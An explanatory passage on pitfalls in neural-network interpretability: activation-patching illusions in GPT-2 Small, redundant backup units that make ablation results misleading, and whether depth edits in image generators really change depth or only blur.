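The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model has to supply the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary". Makelov and colleagues searched two places in the network for a direction that represents which name comes first, and swapped the value along that direction between sentences. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means that, on average, the model has no preference left.

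| What they swapped | Inside one layer's small network | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they had found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects, as expected if the model uses the direction. Inside the layer, leaving out the part that the model ignores removed most of the effect. The researchers could find an effective direction there even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the layer had learned.

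Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the true explanation is hard to define in such cases, because the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, though they think this is less likely. Either way, the comparison in the table is a useful check. Researchers could apply it to the depth edits in Stable Diffusion by repeating them with only the part of each edit that can affect the next layer.

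### Backup units

The opposite mistake is to see that removing a unit has no effect and conclude that the network doesn't use it. Suppose the output is the larger of two units' values, and both values are 5. Removing either unit leaves the output at 5, but removing both reduces it to 0. Makelov and colleagues describe earlier work on language models in which some components become active only after a researcher removes another.

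The image generators may be similarly redundant. One unit in a kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator could also produce large windows while this unit was inactive. Removing 20 tree units from the church generator still left nearly half of the tree area. Redundancy may also partly explain why no answers changed when Sharma switched off eight aircraft features one at a time.

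Removing units in groups helps, as it did for the ski resorts. Researchers can also check whether other units in later layers become more active after a unit is removed. If they do, an unchanged output isn't evidence that the network didn't use the removed unit.

### Depth or a cue to depth?

An edit can avoid all these problems and still not involve depth. A generator might have a feature for blur and none for distance. Photographs often have blurred backgrounds, so a probe could still use the blur feature to predict distance. Turning the feature up would blur part of the picture. MiDaS estimates distance from a picture's appearance, so it might then give a greater distance for that part, and the edit would count as a success.

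Chen and colleagues ran a further experiment that leaves this possibility open. They inserted a second copy of the main object into the depth map and gradually moved it back. In the new pictures, the second object seemed farther and farther away. In some it became blurred, which fits a feature for blur as well as one for depth. In another it became smaller, which a feature for blur wouldn't explain. But the researchers had already shrunk the object in the edited map to respect perspective, so its size isn't independent evidence. They made these edits by hand and didn't measure the effect over the whole test set.

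A better test would check for effects of distance other than blur. If an edit moves a chair back in a room, a table in front of it should hide more of it, and the chair's feet should meet the floor higher up in the picture. If the chair only becomes blurred, the edit has changed the focus rather than the distance. Researchers could also train the probe on rendered scenes in which near things are blurred as often as far ones. Blur then doesn't predict distance, so the probe has to rely on something else, and an edit based on that probe is less likely to work by changing the blur.

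In networks that take photographs as input, too, changing a feature can show that the network uses it without showing what it represents. Suppose a robot brakes whenever one of its features indicates that something is close. Setting the feature to "close" makes the robot brake, whether the feature represents distance or the sharpness of the image. To tell which, an engineer has to refocus the camera on a distant wall without altering the activations directly. If the robot brakes, the feature represents sharpness.
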